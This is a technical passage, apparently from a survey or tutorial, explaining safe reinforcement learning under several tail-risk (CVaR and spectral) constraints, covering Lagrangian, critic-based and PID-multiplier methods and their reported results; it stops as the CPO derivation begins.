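# Constrained policy optimisation with several risk constraints: inner and outer problems in safe reinforcement learning

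## Safe reinforcement learning with several limits on risk

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning also measures what the designers want to keep low, such as collisions, falls or wasted energy, as numbers called costs, and sets a limit on each. Designers could instead subtract every harm from the reward and tune the weights by hand, but Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, object that this is slow because checking each new reward takes another round of training.

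Most methods limit the average cost. A harder version of the problem has several costs and limits how bad the worst episodes may be. For example, Kim, Lee and Oh trained simulated robots, some with four legs and one with two, to follow commands for walking speed and turning. The reward rises as the robot's velocity gets closer to the command. Separate costs penalise tilting the body too far, letting it sink too low, and missing the feet's scheduled contact with the ground.

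### The constrained Markov decision process

At each time step the agent observes a state s (for the robot, its joint angles and speeds, the direction of gravity and the current command) and takes an action a (new target positions for the joints). The environment then moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on s and a, not on earlier states or actions. This is the Markov property, which gives the Markov decision process its name. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. In practice it is a neural network with parameters θ.

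Every step yields a reward, and the return is the discounted sum of the rewards over an episode,

$$G_R=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t ,$$

where the discount factor γ is a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds N cost functions $C_1,\dots,C_N$ and N thresholds $d_1,\dots,d_N$. Each cost has a discounted sum of its own, the cost return $G_{C_i}$. The robot has N = 3. Suppose its tilt cost is 1 at every step in which the body leans by more than 15 degrees, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, a robot that leans all the time collects 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, so a threshold of 2.5 allows it to lean for roughly 2.5% of the time.

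The same policy produces different returns in different episodes because the environment, and often the policy, is random. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state s onward under policy π. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the first action is also fixed. The advantage, $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$, is how much better or worse that action is than what the policy does on average in that state. Costs have values and advantages too, but a positive cost advantage means the action is worse than average. If the expected future tilt cost from the robot's present pose is 3, and a long stride would raise it to 3.8, the stride has a tilt-cost advantage of 0.8.

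The goal in a classical CMDP is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those that keep each expected cost return at or below its threshold.

### Why a limit on the average is not enough

Two policies with very different risks can both satisfy a threshold of 5 on the average return of one cost. The steady policy has a cost return of exactly 4 in every episode. The erratic policy has a cost return of 0 in 96% of episodes and 100 in the other 4%, which also averages 4. For a robot, the first could mean a constant slight wobble and the second a bad fall in one run out of 25.

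Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, also argue that for self-driving cars, a limit on expected cost leaves room for dangerous behaviour in situations that the policy seldom meets. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured this problem in policies that five standard algorithms had trained on three simulated navigation tasks. They ran each policy for 100 episodes, and the ten episodes with the highest costs averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget of 25.

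That gap is large, but it doesn't fit the paper's title neatly, because nearly all of these policies also broke the limit on average cost. The exception came from CPO (constrained policy optimisation), which solves a small constrained problem at every update. On one task its average cost was 19, well within the limit, while its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. Each of these figures comes from one to four training runs.

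### CVaR and spectral risk measures

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the mean cost return over the worst 1−α share of outcomes, so α = 0.75 refers to the worst quarter. Many authors instead label the level by the size of the tail. For example, Tetteh and Fleming write CVaR 0.1 for the worst tenth, which is α = 0.9 in the convention used here.

The steady policy has a CVaR of 4 at every level. For the erratic policy at α = 0.75, the worst quarter consists of the 4% of episodes that cost 100 and another 21% that cost nothing:

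$$\frac{0.04\times 100+0.21\times 0}{0.25}=16 .$$

The steady policy meets a threshold of 5 on this quantity, but the erratic one does not. The erratic policy's CVaR is 40 at α = 0.9 and 100 when α is 0.96 or higher. At α = 0, the worst share includes every outcome, so CVaR is the ordinary mean.

The 21% of costless episodes in that sum can look odd, and a common shortcut leaves them out. It defines CVaR as the mean of all outcomes beyond the α-quantile, the value that a share α of outcomes do not exceed. For the erratic policy the 75% quantile is 0. The mean of everything strictly above it is 100, the mean of everything at or above it is 4, and neither is the average of the worst quarter. The finance paper *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* derives the properties of CVaR for lumpy distributions of this sort. Writing CVaR as an average of quantiles avoids the trouble:

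$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 F_X^{-1}(u)\,du ,$$

where $F_X^{-1}(u)$ is the u-quantile of the random cost X.

CVaR gives every outcome in the tail equal weight and everything else none. A spectral risk measure allows other weightings:

$$R_\sigma(X)=\int_0^1 F_X^{-1}(u)\,\sigma(u)\,du .$$

The weight function σ, called the spectrum, is never negative, never falls as u rises towards the worst outcomes, and integrates to 1. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, worked out which weight functions make the risk measure "coherent". Among other things, coherence means that the risk of two losses combined never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. CVaR has the spectrum σ(u) = 1/(1−α) for u ≥ α and 0 below. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, also use a power spectrum,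 $\sigma(u)=u^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}/(1-\alpha)$, which at α = 0.75 is 4u³ and rises smoothly instead of jumping. The erratic policy scores about 15.1 with this spectrum. If two policies have the same average cost in the worst quarter of outcomes and differ only in how unevenly the cost is spread there, their CVaR is the same, but the more uneven policy has a higher risk under the power spectrum.

With these definitions, the problem with several risk limits is

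$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[G_R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad R_{\sigma_i}(G_{C_i})\le d_i\quad\text{for } i=1,\dots,N .$$

Each limit at α = 0.75 applies to the quarter of episodes with the highest values of its own cost. The episodes in which the robot tilts most may not be those with the worst foot errors, so three such limits can together cover up to three quarters of all episodes.

### What goes wrong when the limit is on the tail

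If an agent tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose between two policies, its average cost is halfway between the average costs of the two policies. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* that this linearity makes the CMDP with average costs a linear program when the number of states and actions is finite and the environment's probabilities are known. Computers can solve linear programs exactly and efficiently. The unknowns are the frequencies with which the agent visits each state and takes each action there, and the reward and costs are weighted sums of those frequencies.

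CVaR is not linear in this sense. Suppose one policy always has a cost of 10, and another has a cost of 0 in 97.5% of episodes and 100 in 2.5%. Both have a CVaR of 10 at α = 0.75. If a coin toss decides which policy to use in each episode, the cost is 100 in 1.25% of episodes and 10 in half of them. The average cost over the worst quarter of episodes is then (0.0125 × 100 + 0.2375 × 10)/0.25 = 14.5, so the mixture exceeds a CVaR limit of 10 that both policies satisfy.

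The Bellman equation goes too. For an average cost it reads

$$V_C^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[c+\gamma V_C^\pi(s')\big],$$

where c is the cost of the present step and s′ the next state. Most reinforcement learning leans on this recursion, because it lets an algorithm estimate long-run consequences from single steps. CVaR has no such recursion on the ordinary state: it is neither additive nor Markovian, as *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run CVaR Criterion* (2022) puts it. Whether an episode belongs to the worst quarter depends on its total cost and on how that total compares with the totals of all other episodes. The robot's current pose contains neither piece of information.

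Under a CVaR limit, the best action can depend on the cost the agent has already incurred. Ignoring discounting, suppose the robot stumbles in the first half of a quarter of its episodes, at a cost of 20, and otherwise incurs no cost in the first half. By halfway it is upright and in the same state whether or not it stumbled. For the second half it can walk fast, at a cost of 5 and with more reward, or carefully, at a cost of 1. The worst quarter consists of the episodes with a stumble. If CVaR at α = 0.75 is limited to 21, a policy that depends only on the current state has to choose careful walking every time, because any chance of fast walking after a stumble raises the CVaR above 21. A policy that also depends on past cost can choose careful walking after a stumble and fast walking in the other three quarters of episodes, and its CVaR is still exactly 21.

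The usual solution is to add a variable to the state that tracks the running total, so that a policy without further memory can be optimal again. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, trace this method to work by Bäuerle and Ott in 2011. Kim, Cho and colleagues use it with one running total for each cost. One drawback is that the extra variable is continuous. Another is that, in the original construction, the whole learning signal arrives at the end of the episode, which Muni and colleagues set out to fix by spreading the signal over the steps.

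Another option is to change the risk measure. Instead of applying CVaR once to the total cost (static risk, as in the robot's limits), one can apply it at every step to the cost of that step plus the risk of what follows (dynamic, or nested, risk). *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) notes that dynamic risk is consistent over time, so a policy that looks only at the current state is always good enough. But dynamic CVaR no longer measures the average cost of the worst quarter of episodes. Suppose there are two independent steps, each costing 4 with probability one quarter and 0 otherwise. The worst quarter of totals averages 5. The nested calculation assumes the worst quarter at both steps and gives 8, a total that occurs in only one episode out of sixteen. The example suggests why *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) finds that fixed risk measures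 at each decision step often make policies overly conservative.

### Penalties, gradients and trust regions

The simplest way to handle a limit during training is to turn it into a penalty. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the expected return and $J_C(\pi)$ for the expected cost return. The Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0 ,$$

that is, the reward minus λ times the excess cost. For a fixed multiplier λ this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each step pays r − λc. The algorithm improves the policy for the current λ, measures the cost and then adjusts λ by a small multiple of $J_C(\pi)-d$, never letting it drop below zero. While the policy breaks the limit, λ rises and cost becomes more expensive; once there is slack, λ falls. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret λ as a price. With a threshold of 5, a measured cost of 8 and a step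 size of 0.1, the price goes up by 0.3.

This adjustment depends only on the average cost, so the steady and the erratic policy, which both average 4, change λ by the same amount. Tetteh and Fleming point out this limitation in the standard methods. Replacing $J_C$ with CVaR makes λ respond to the tail of the cost distribution. But the penalty is then no longer a sum of per-step costs, so the ordinary algorithms do not apply directly.

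The improvement of the policy usually comes from a policy gradient. The derivative of the expected return with respect to the policy's parameters is

$$\nabla_\theta J_R(\theta)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_R^{\pi}(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big],$$

with the expectation over the states and actions that the current policy produces (earlier ones weigh more, because of the discount). The agent runs its policy, estimates the advantage of each action it took, and shifts θ so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less so. The same formula with a cost advantage gives the gradient of an expected cost, and a step against that gradient lowers the cost.

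A plain gradient step measures distance in the parameters, but equal changes in a parameter can have very different effects on the policy's behaviour. For example, if a parameter sets the probability of an action through a logistic curve, moving it from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 50% to 73%, while moving it from 5 to 6 raises it only from 99.3% to 99.8%. The natural gradient corrects for this by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how strongly small changes in the parameters alter the action probabilities. If F has no inverse, a pseudo-inverse works instead. The resulting direction gives the most improvement for a given small change in the policy's behaviour.

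A trust region then limits the size of the update, because the advantages come from the old policy's data and become unreliable once the new policy behaves very differently. The usual measure of the change is the KL divergence, which describes how much one probability distribution differs from another, averaged over the visited states. The update maximises an estimate of the new return while keeping the KL divergence at or below a small number ε. For small steps, the divergence is approximately ½gᵀFg, where g is the change in the parameters. If there are no other limits, the best step lies along the natural gradient. Kim, Lee and Oh add the safety limits to this problem, so each update maximises the estimated return while keeping the new policy close to the old one and within every safety threshold.

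### Several limits at once

With N limits, the Lagrangian has N multipliers, and each rises or falls with the violation of its own limit. The formulation otherwise changes little, but the multipliers interact during training because they all act on one policy. For example, raising the multiplier on tilt changes the gait, which changes the foot timing and therefore the multiplier on foot timing. Kim, Lee and Oh cite earlier evidence that multipliers can make training unstable. Zhou and colleagues find that when methods combine the reward and all the costs in a weighted sum, it is hard to choose weights that keep one constraint from overshadowing another.

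The gradients of different costs can also conflict. The change in θ that lowers the tilt cost fastest may raise the cost for low body height. A constraint with large gradients can also dominate the sum of the gradients, even if its violation is the least serious. An algorithm can avoid these problems by reducing the cost for only one violated limit at each update, but this can be slow, and the update does nothing to keep the other costs within their limits.

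The trust region may also contain no policy that satisfies every constraint. For example, an untrained robot falls over constantly, and the trust region around its policy may contain only policies that also make it fall constantly. The constrained problem within that region then has no solution, although a good policy exists further away, and the algorithm needs a separate recovery rule.

Worse, the designers may have chosen thresholds that no policy can meet together. The multiplier of some broken limit can then keep rising indefinitely. Theoretical work tends to assume that this does not happen. Kushwaha and colleagues take the set of allowed policies to be non-empty, and the convergence proof of Kim, Cho and colleagues needs a policy that meets every limit with some margin. In practice it is hard to tell an impossible limit from a failure of training. When Tetteh and Fleming tried four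 families of stricter constraints on a navigation task dense with hazards, the reward fell towards zero while the worst tenth of episodes still had a cost above about 130, against a budget of 25. On two simulated running tasks, by contrast, several methods brought the cost of the worst episodes within budget and kept the reward. One possible explanation they offer is that the hazards lie where the navigating robot has to go, but their runs cannot rule out a better policy that none of the methods found.

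### Two levels

Spectral risk measures make the problem more manageable because, once an auxiliary quantity called the risk parameter β is fixed, the risk becomes an expectation plus a constant. This sum, called a sub-risk measure, is never less than the true risk. For CVaR, β is a single number, a guess at where the tail begins. For other spectra, β may be a list of such numbers. Each of the robot's three costs needs its own β.

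The inner problem is to find the policy with the highest expected return under the limits set by these guesses. Because a sub-risk is never lower than the original risk, any policy that meets these limits is also safe by the original measure. However, a poor guess makes the limits unnecessarily tight, and the inner problem may then yield an overly cautious policy or none at all. The outer problem is to find the guesses, or values of β, for which the inner problem's best policy has the highest expected return.

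## A Lagrangian for tail risk: Chow and colleagues and the methods that followed

A penalty method needs a constraint that an agent can estimate and differentiate from the episodes it runs. This is awkward when CVaR is written as an average of quantiles. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) used the risk parameter β to avoid this difficulty and built a Lagrangian method on it. Some later methods keep β, while others compute CVaR from a learned model of the cost distribution instead.

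### Turning CVaR into an expectation

Chow and colleagues minimise one expected cost while limiting the CVaR of another. With a reward in place of the first cost, their problem is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[G_R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G_C)\le d .$$

They rewrite the constraint with a formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev, who developed it for finance:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\min_{\beta}\Big\{\beta+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(X-\beta)^+\big]\Big\},$$

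where $(x)^+$ equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The expression in braces is the sub-risk measure for CVaR. It adds to β a charge for every unit of cost beyond it. At α = 0.75 the charge is 4 per unit.

The erratic policy has a cost of 0 in 96% of episodes and 100 in the rest. With β = 0 the expression is 0 + 4 × 4 = 16, which is the correct CVaR. With β = 10 it is 10 + 4 × 0.04 × 90 = 24.4, and with β = −5 it is 31. The minimum always lies at the α-quantile, which is 0 here.

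The agent can now choose β together with the policy, and the problem stays the same. A policy that meets the sub-risk limit is safe whatever β is, and every safe policy meets that limit when β is its own α-quantile. The Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\beta,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}[G_R]-\lambda\Big(\beta+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(G_C-\beta)^+\big]-d\Big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0 .$$

The algorithm looks for a saddle point, a combination at which no change in the policy or β raises L and no change in λ lowers it.

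### Three updates at three speeds

Taken literally, this calls for three nested loops. The innermost would find the best β for one policy and one λ. The middle loop would improve the policy and rerun the innermost loop after every change, and the outermost would adjust λ and rerun both. That would be too slow to be practical, so Chow and colleagues run all three at once. Each iteration collects a batch of episodes with the current policy, then updates β, the policy and λ.

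First, β moves towards the quantile. It rises if more than a share 1−α of the episodes have a cost of at least β, and falls if fewer do. At α = 0.75, with 40% of episodes at or above β, it rises by λ × (0.40/0.25 − 1) = 0.6λ, times a step size.

The algorithm then updates the policy. It scores each episode as its return minus λ/(1−α) times the amount by which its cost exceeds β, and uses a policy gradient to make the actions in high-scoring episodes more likely. With λ = 1 and α = 0.75, an episode with a return of 50 and a cost 3 above β scores 38. An episode with a cost below β receives no penalty.

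Finally, the algorithm raises or lowers λ in proportion to the gap between the estimated sub-risk and d. It caps λ, and if λ settles at the cap, it doubles the cap and starts again.

The step sizes make this equivalent to nesting, at least in the long run. All three shrink slowly enough that the variables can still move any distance, but fast enough that the noise dies out. β's step size shrinks most slowly and λ's fastest, so the ratio of λ's step size to the policy's goes to zero, as does the ratio of the policy's to β's. For example, the step sizes at iteration k could be $k^{-0.6}$ for β, $k^{-0.8}$ for the policy and $k^{-1}$ for λ. After 100,000 iterations they are 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001. The policy and λ then barely change while β settles at the quantile for the current policy, and both β and the policy settle before λ changes much. After 100 iterations, however, each step size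 is only about 2.5 times the next, so early training doesn't resemble nested loops much.

This scheme updates β in the innermost loop. The division into an outer problem over β and an inner problem over policies reverses that order, but both methods search for the same best pair of policy and β.

### Why the state must carry the accumulated cost

The penalty depends on the total cost of an episode, which is only known at the end. Gradients from whole episodes work but are noisy, especially when episodes are long. Chow and colleagues therefore add actor-critic versions, which use a learned estimate of the value function (the critic) to improve the policy after every step.

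Chow and colleagues add a budget b to the state so that the critic has a Bellman equation. The budget starts at β, and a step with cost c changes it to (b − c)/γ, where dividing by γ offsets the discounting. If the budget is negative at the end of the episode, each unit below zero adds a penalty of λ/(1−α). A positive budget adds none. With this extended state, the penalised problem is an ordinary Markov decision process.

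The robot in the earlier example stumbles in a quarter of its episodes, at a cost of 20. Whether or not it stumbles, it can then walk fast at a cost of 5 or carefully at a cost of 1. With β = 20 and no discounting, a stumble reduces the budget to 0, so careful walking then incurs a penalty of 4λ and fast walking one of 20λ. Without a stumble, the budget is still 20 and fast walking incurs no penalty.

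*Saute RL* (2022) takes a similar approach, using a remaining safety budget. Its appendix points out that Bäuerle and Ott's classic result on such policies covers minimising CVaR, whereas Chow and colleagues use it for a problem with a CVaR constraint. The form of the optimal policy in the constrained case may therefore still be open.

### The experiments

In the first test, a buyer has up to 20 steps to purchase a good. At each step the price doubles with probability 0.65 or halves with probability 0.35, and the buyer either accepts the price or pays 0.1 to wait. The limit on CVaR is 3 at α = 0.95. After training on batches of 500,000 simulated episodes, Chow and colleagues ran each final policy 10,000 times.

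| Method | Mean cost | CVaR at α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no risk limit | 1.177 | 4.464 |
| Policy gradient, CVaR limit | 1.997 | 2.000 |
| Actor-critic, no risk limit | 1.113 | 3.331 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR limit, all updates at every step | 1.326 | 2.145 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR limit, β updated after each episode | 1.343 | 2.208 |

All three risk-limited policies have a CVaR well below the limit. The policy-gradient version has an average cost about 50% higher than the actor-critic versions, for almost the same CVaR. Chow and colleagues attribute the unused room to local optima and suggest choosing at random between the cautious policy and the risk-neutral one, with the probability set so that CVaR reaches the limit. They justify this by the convexity of CVaR, but that property concerns sums of random costs and doesn't extend to a random choice between policies. The suggestion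 still works, because CVaR changes continuously with the probability and so equals the limit of 3 at some value.

The second test used an Adobe simulator of visitors to a company's website. The agent chose one of four types of advertisement at each of 15 steps and earned 1 for a click. The limit required the average return in the tail to be at least 0.12. With this limit, the tail average for policy gradient rose from 0.037 to 0.126, while the mean return fell from 0.396 to 0.287. For the actor-critic method, the tail average rose from 0 to 0.137 and the mean fell from 0.581 to 0.253.

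The paper's formula defines the tail as the worst 5% of users, but the results fit an average over everyone except the best 5%, which is a much milder test of tail risk. A single click is worth at least 0.75 after discounting. For the worst 5% to average above zero, more than 95% of users would have to click, and the mean would then exceed 0.7, above the reported mean.

### Why the guarantee is only local

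Chow and colleagues prove that the policy converges with probability one to a local optimum. They assume finitely many states and actions, episodes of bounded length, and a policy that meets the limit with some margin. For the actor-critic versions the proof also assumes samples from a discounted distribution of states, which an agent doesn't get by simply following its policy.

A gradient method compares a policy only with its near neighbours, and under a CVaR limit the safe policies can form disconnected sets. The two policies described earlier both have a CVaR of 10, but every coin-toss mixture of them has a higher one. If the limit is 10 and one policy earns more reward, an agent that starts at the other would have to break the limit to reach it through these mixtures, so it may well stay where it is. Separately, there is no general proof that this Lagrangian problem has the same optimal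 value as the constrained problem, which matters for later methods.

With N limits, each cost gets its own risk parameter and multiplier:

$$L=\mathbb{E}[G_R]-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\Big(\beta_i+\frac{1}{1-\alpha_i}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(G_{C_i}-\beta_i)^+\big]-d_i\Big).$$

The state needs N budgets as well. For a given policy, the risk parameters don't interact, since each $\beta_i$ tracks a quantile of its own cost, but the penalties add up within an episode. Suppose all multipliers are 1 and all levels are 0.75, and the walking robot finishes an episode with a return of 50, a tilt cost 3 above its β and a foot-timing cost 2 above its own. The score is 50 − 4 × (3 + 2) = 30. Chow and colleagues prove the argument from separate timescales for a single constraint, though it seems as if it should extend to several.

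### Methods that keep the risk parameter

In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022) combine the same construction with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set ratio in one update, which takes less computation than the trust region it replaces. Their method, CPPO, limits how low the return may be in the worst episodes and has no separate safety cost. They aim for robustness to disturbed physics or observations, and prove a bound on the resulting loss of reward that grows with the gap in value between the best and worst states. They use CVaR as a softer version of the worst case.

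CPPO also updates its limit during training, setting it to the mean return of the worst episodes in the previous round, taken over a larger share of episodes than the constraint covers. For instance, the mean return of the worst 10% of episodes might have to at least match that of the worst 20% in the previous round. The designer doesn't have to pick a number before knowing what the agent can achieve, but the final policy isn't trained to meet a safety limit fixed in advance.

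On five simulated locomotion tasks with ten training runs each, CPPO's average reward was 4% to 50% higher than PPO's. A neural-network version of the earlier Chow and Ghavamzadeh algorithm did far worse. On the one-legged Hopper task, it scored 1,039, compared with 888 for a plain policy gradient, 2,726 for PPO and 3,145 for CPPO. Most of CPPO's lead over the older method therefore probably comes from PPO.

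*CVaR-Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Leng and colleagues, 2024) returns to limits on cost with a method called CVaR-CPO. According to *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026), CVaR-CPO keeps the budget in the state and adds a distributional critic. The critic builds its quantiles from increments that cannot be negative, so its estimated 80% quantile cannot fall below its 70% quantile. CVaR-CPO learns on-policy, so each update needs fresh episodes from the current policy.

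He and colleagues adapt it to off-policy learning, which reuses stored experience from older policies. A critic trained on such data can't reliably estimate the current quantile, so they update β by counting how many recent episodes have a cost above it, much as Chow and colleagues do. In their robot-navigation tests, this version reached the goal in 98.3% of runs, compared with 76% for CVaR-CPO and 90% for a Lagrangian method that limits only the average cost.

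This is weak evidence about tail constraints, because He and colleagues report average costs but not CVaR. And their multiplier responds to the sum of β and the average episode cost rather than to CVaR. For the erratic policy at α = 0.75, that sum is about 4, while the CVaR is 16.

### Methods that read CVaR from a critic

All methods that estimate the tail from episodes have little data to work with. At α = 0.99, only one episode in a hundred contributes to the penalty, and its excess cost is multiplied by a hundred, so the estimate is noisy. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) cites this noise as a reason to use a different penalty. It trains several ordinary critics and makes the policy avoid actions on which their cost predictions disagree. Over 175 runs, no competing method had both a higher mean return and a lower mean CVaR than BCPPO on any task. However, disagreement between critics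 measures how little the agent knows, so it can miss the risk in an action the agent understands well.

A distributional critic is another solution, because it learns from every step and predicts the tail for each state and action. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) calculates CVaR from such a critic in closed form. It also feeds the risk level to the policy as an input, so users can make the trained agent more or less cautious.

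WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic), which Yang, Simão and colleagues published in 2021, turns this idea into a constraint. It extends soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm that rewards the policy for staying somewhat random. *GIN* (2022), a paper on autonomous driving, explains that WCSAC treats the future cost of each state and action as a normal distribution and limits the resulting CVaR. With a predicted mean μ and variance v, the estimate is

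$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(s,a)\approx \mu(s,a)+\frac{\phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\big)}{1-\alpha}\sqrt{v(s,a)} ,$$

where φ and Φ are the density and distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At α = 0.75 this is the mean plus 1.27 standard deviations.

The method needs neither β nor a budget, but it assumes a normal curve, which fits rare disasters poorly. The erratic policy has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 19.6. The formula gives 28.9 at α = 0.75, where the true value is 16, and 46 at α = 0.96, where the true value is 100. The 2023 distributional version replaces the normal curve with learned quantiles.

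Tetteh and Fleming reimplemented the normal version with a fixed multiplier and tested it on four locomotion tasks with a cost budget of 25. The average cost in the worst tenth of episodes was 0 on HalfCheetah, 4.5 on Ant, 34 on Walker2d and 180 on Hopper. On Ant, the robot stayed within the budget but failed at the task, with a return of −683. Because the original adapts its multiplier, these results are better evidence about the critic than about the whole method.

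The critic estimates risk separately for each state, so averaging its CVaR over starting states can understate the CVaR over all episodes, even if its quantiles are accurate. Suppose that half of the starting states always lead to a cost of 0 and the other half to a cost of 8. Each state's CVaR equals its cost, and the average over states is 4. But the worst quarter of all episodes consists entirely of 8s, so the overall CVaR at α = 0.75 is 8. A limit of 5 therefore looks satisfied on average, although the overall CVaR exceeds it by 3.

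The error always goes in this direction because, in the formula with β, overall CVaR uses one β for all episodes, whereas the average of separate CVaRs allows a different β for every state, and choosing β separately can only lower the result. Even a limit on the CVaR of every starting state would not be enough, because, as with the coin toss between two policies, a mixture of states that each have a CVaR of 10 can have an overall CVaR of 14.5.

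Ying and colleagues prove a related inequality for another shortcut, which takes the expected return from each state first and then the CVaR over states. This shortcut also understates the risk, because taking the expectation removes the randomness within an episode. A critic without a budget has a further limitation in the middle of an episode, because it predicts only the cost still to come. After the robot's stumble, its prediction leaves out the 20 units already incurred.

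### Multipliers that follow observed episodes

Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, keep the critic for the policy but take the multiplier away from it. In WCSAC, the critic's own risk estimate drives λ, and if the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too small. Their method, SL-SAC, stores the total costs of recent episodes in a sliding window and updates

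$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}-d)\big),$$

where η is a step size and the hat marks the CVaR of the costs in the window. The policy still pays λ times the critic's CVaR for each state and action.

This partly corrects the state-averaging error. In the example with costs of 0 and 8, the CVaR over the window is 8, so λ rises even though the critic's estimates average 4. However, the critic's estimates still determine which actions are penalised.

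SL-SAC's cost critic learns quantiles, and Keswani and colleagues prove that if these have a root mean square error of δ, CVaR is off by at most $\delta/\sqrt{1-\alpha}$. This bound is 1.4δ for the worst half of outcomes and 10δ for the worst 1%. Keswani and colleagues use the worst half, which is a mild notion of tail risk. The other novelty is that several reward critics learn with added random noise, so that they stay different from one another and don't converge to brittle estimates.

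On ten simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25 and five training runs each, SL-SAC's mean cost was below the limit on every task and was the lowest, or tied for lowest, on seven. On Walker2d it had a return of 3,004 and a cost of 5.1, compared with 2,705 and 29.1 for the quantile version of WCSAC. Results on navigation tasks were less clear. In PointGoal1, where a simple robot has to reach a goal among hazards, SL-SAC had a return of 11.0 at a cost of 16.9, WCSAC had 5.5 at a cost of 3.2, and a PID-controlled method, of a kind described below, had 16.4 at a cost of 17.4. No method met the limit of 0.1 in a driving simulator. All these costs are averages over episodes, so they don't show whether the tail was within bounds.

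Multipliers of this kind were among the methods that gave Tetteh and Fleming negative results on hazard-dense navigation. Their multiplier used the worst tenth of the ten latest episodes, which is a single episode, so the signal was very noisy. Their variant with a quantile critic also failed. On a second navigation task, both approaches left the return near zero at every penalty strength, while the worst tenth of episodes had costs between 200 and 420.

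### Oscillating multipliers

A common complaint about Lagrangian methods is that λ overshoots and that the agent breaks its limits while λ is still too low. Both problems follow from the update rule, which adds up past violations. Suppose λ starts at 0 with a step size of 0.1, and the cost is 10 above the limit for 20 updates. By the time the cost falls to the limit, λ has reached 20, and it starts to fall only once the cost is below the limit. The policy becomes too cautious, λ slowly declines, and eventually the cost rises above the limit again. A smaller step size reduces the swings but prolongs the first violation. Convergence proofs that put λ on the slowest timescale therefore give little assurance of safety during training.

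Stooke and colleagues proposed a remedy from control engineering in 2020, which is to set λ with a PID controller. This adds to the running sum a term proportional to the current violation and a term that reacts to how fast the cost is changing. The results were mixed in the comparison by Keswani and colleagues. With soft actor-critic as the base algorithm, the final mean cost was above the limit on three of ten tasks with PID control and on four without it. With TD3 as the base algorithm, it was above the limit on five tasks with PID control and on two without it. These figures describe only the finished policies, so PID control may still have smoothed the training.

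SL-SAC holds λ constant for the first 100,000 steps, so that the multiplier doesn't react to an agent that has barely begun to learn. Tetteh and Fleming never change it. In their one run on Ant with an adaptive multiplier, the return reached 2,715 during training, but the final policy scored −628. With a fixed λ, three runs averaged a return of 2,656, and the cost in the worst tenth of episodes was 0.9. The drawback is that someone has to find the right weight. They used values between 0.06 and 0.15 for navigation and between 20 and 30 for locomotion. With several constraints, there would be several weights to tune together.

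Training with a lower cost limit than the real one can also help. Tetteh and Fleming trained ordinary average-cost methods with a target of 10 or 5 and judged them against a limit of 25. On Hopper, a PPO-based Lagrangian method with a target of 5 had no cost in its worst tenth of episodes and a return of 1,319, compared with 877 for their own tail-aware method. On HalfCheetah, none of the targets they tried made the same method safe. Each setting had only one training run.

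## Constrained policy optimisation: a small constrained problem at every update

A learned multiplier rises only after the agent has broken a limit, so a Lagrangian method can pass through many unsafe policies before reaching a safe one. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, a method designed to keep these intermediate policies nearly safe too. Before each update, CPO estimates how a change in the policy would affect the reward and every cost. It then makes the change with the highest estimated reward among those that keep the estimated costs within their limits.

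### Predicting the next policy's costs

The agent has episodes only from its current policy π, but it has to judge a candidate policy π′ that it has never run. CPO starts from the performance-difference identity, which goes back to work by Kakade and Langford in 2002:

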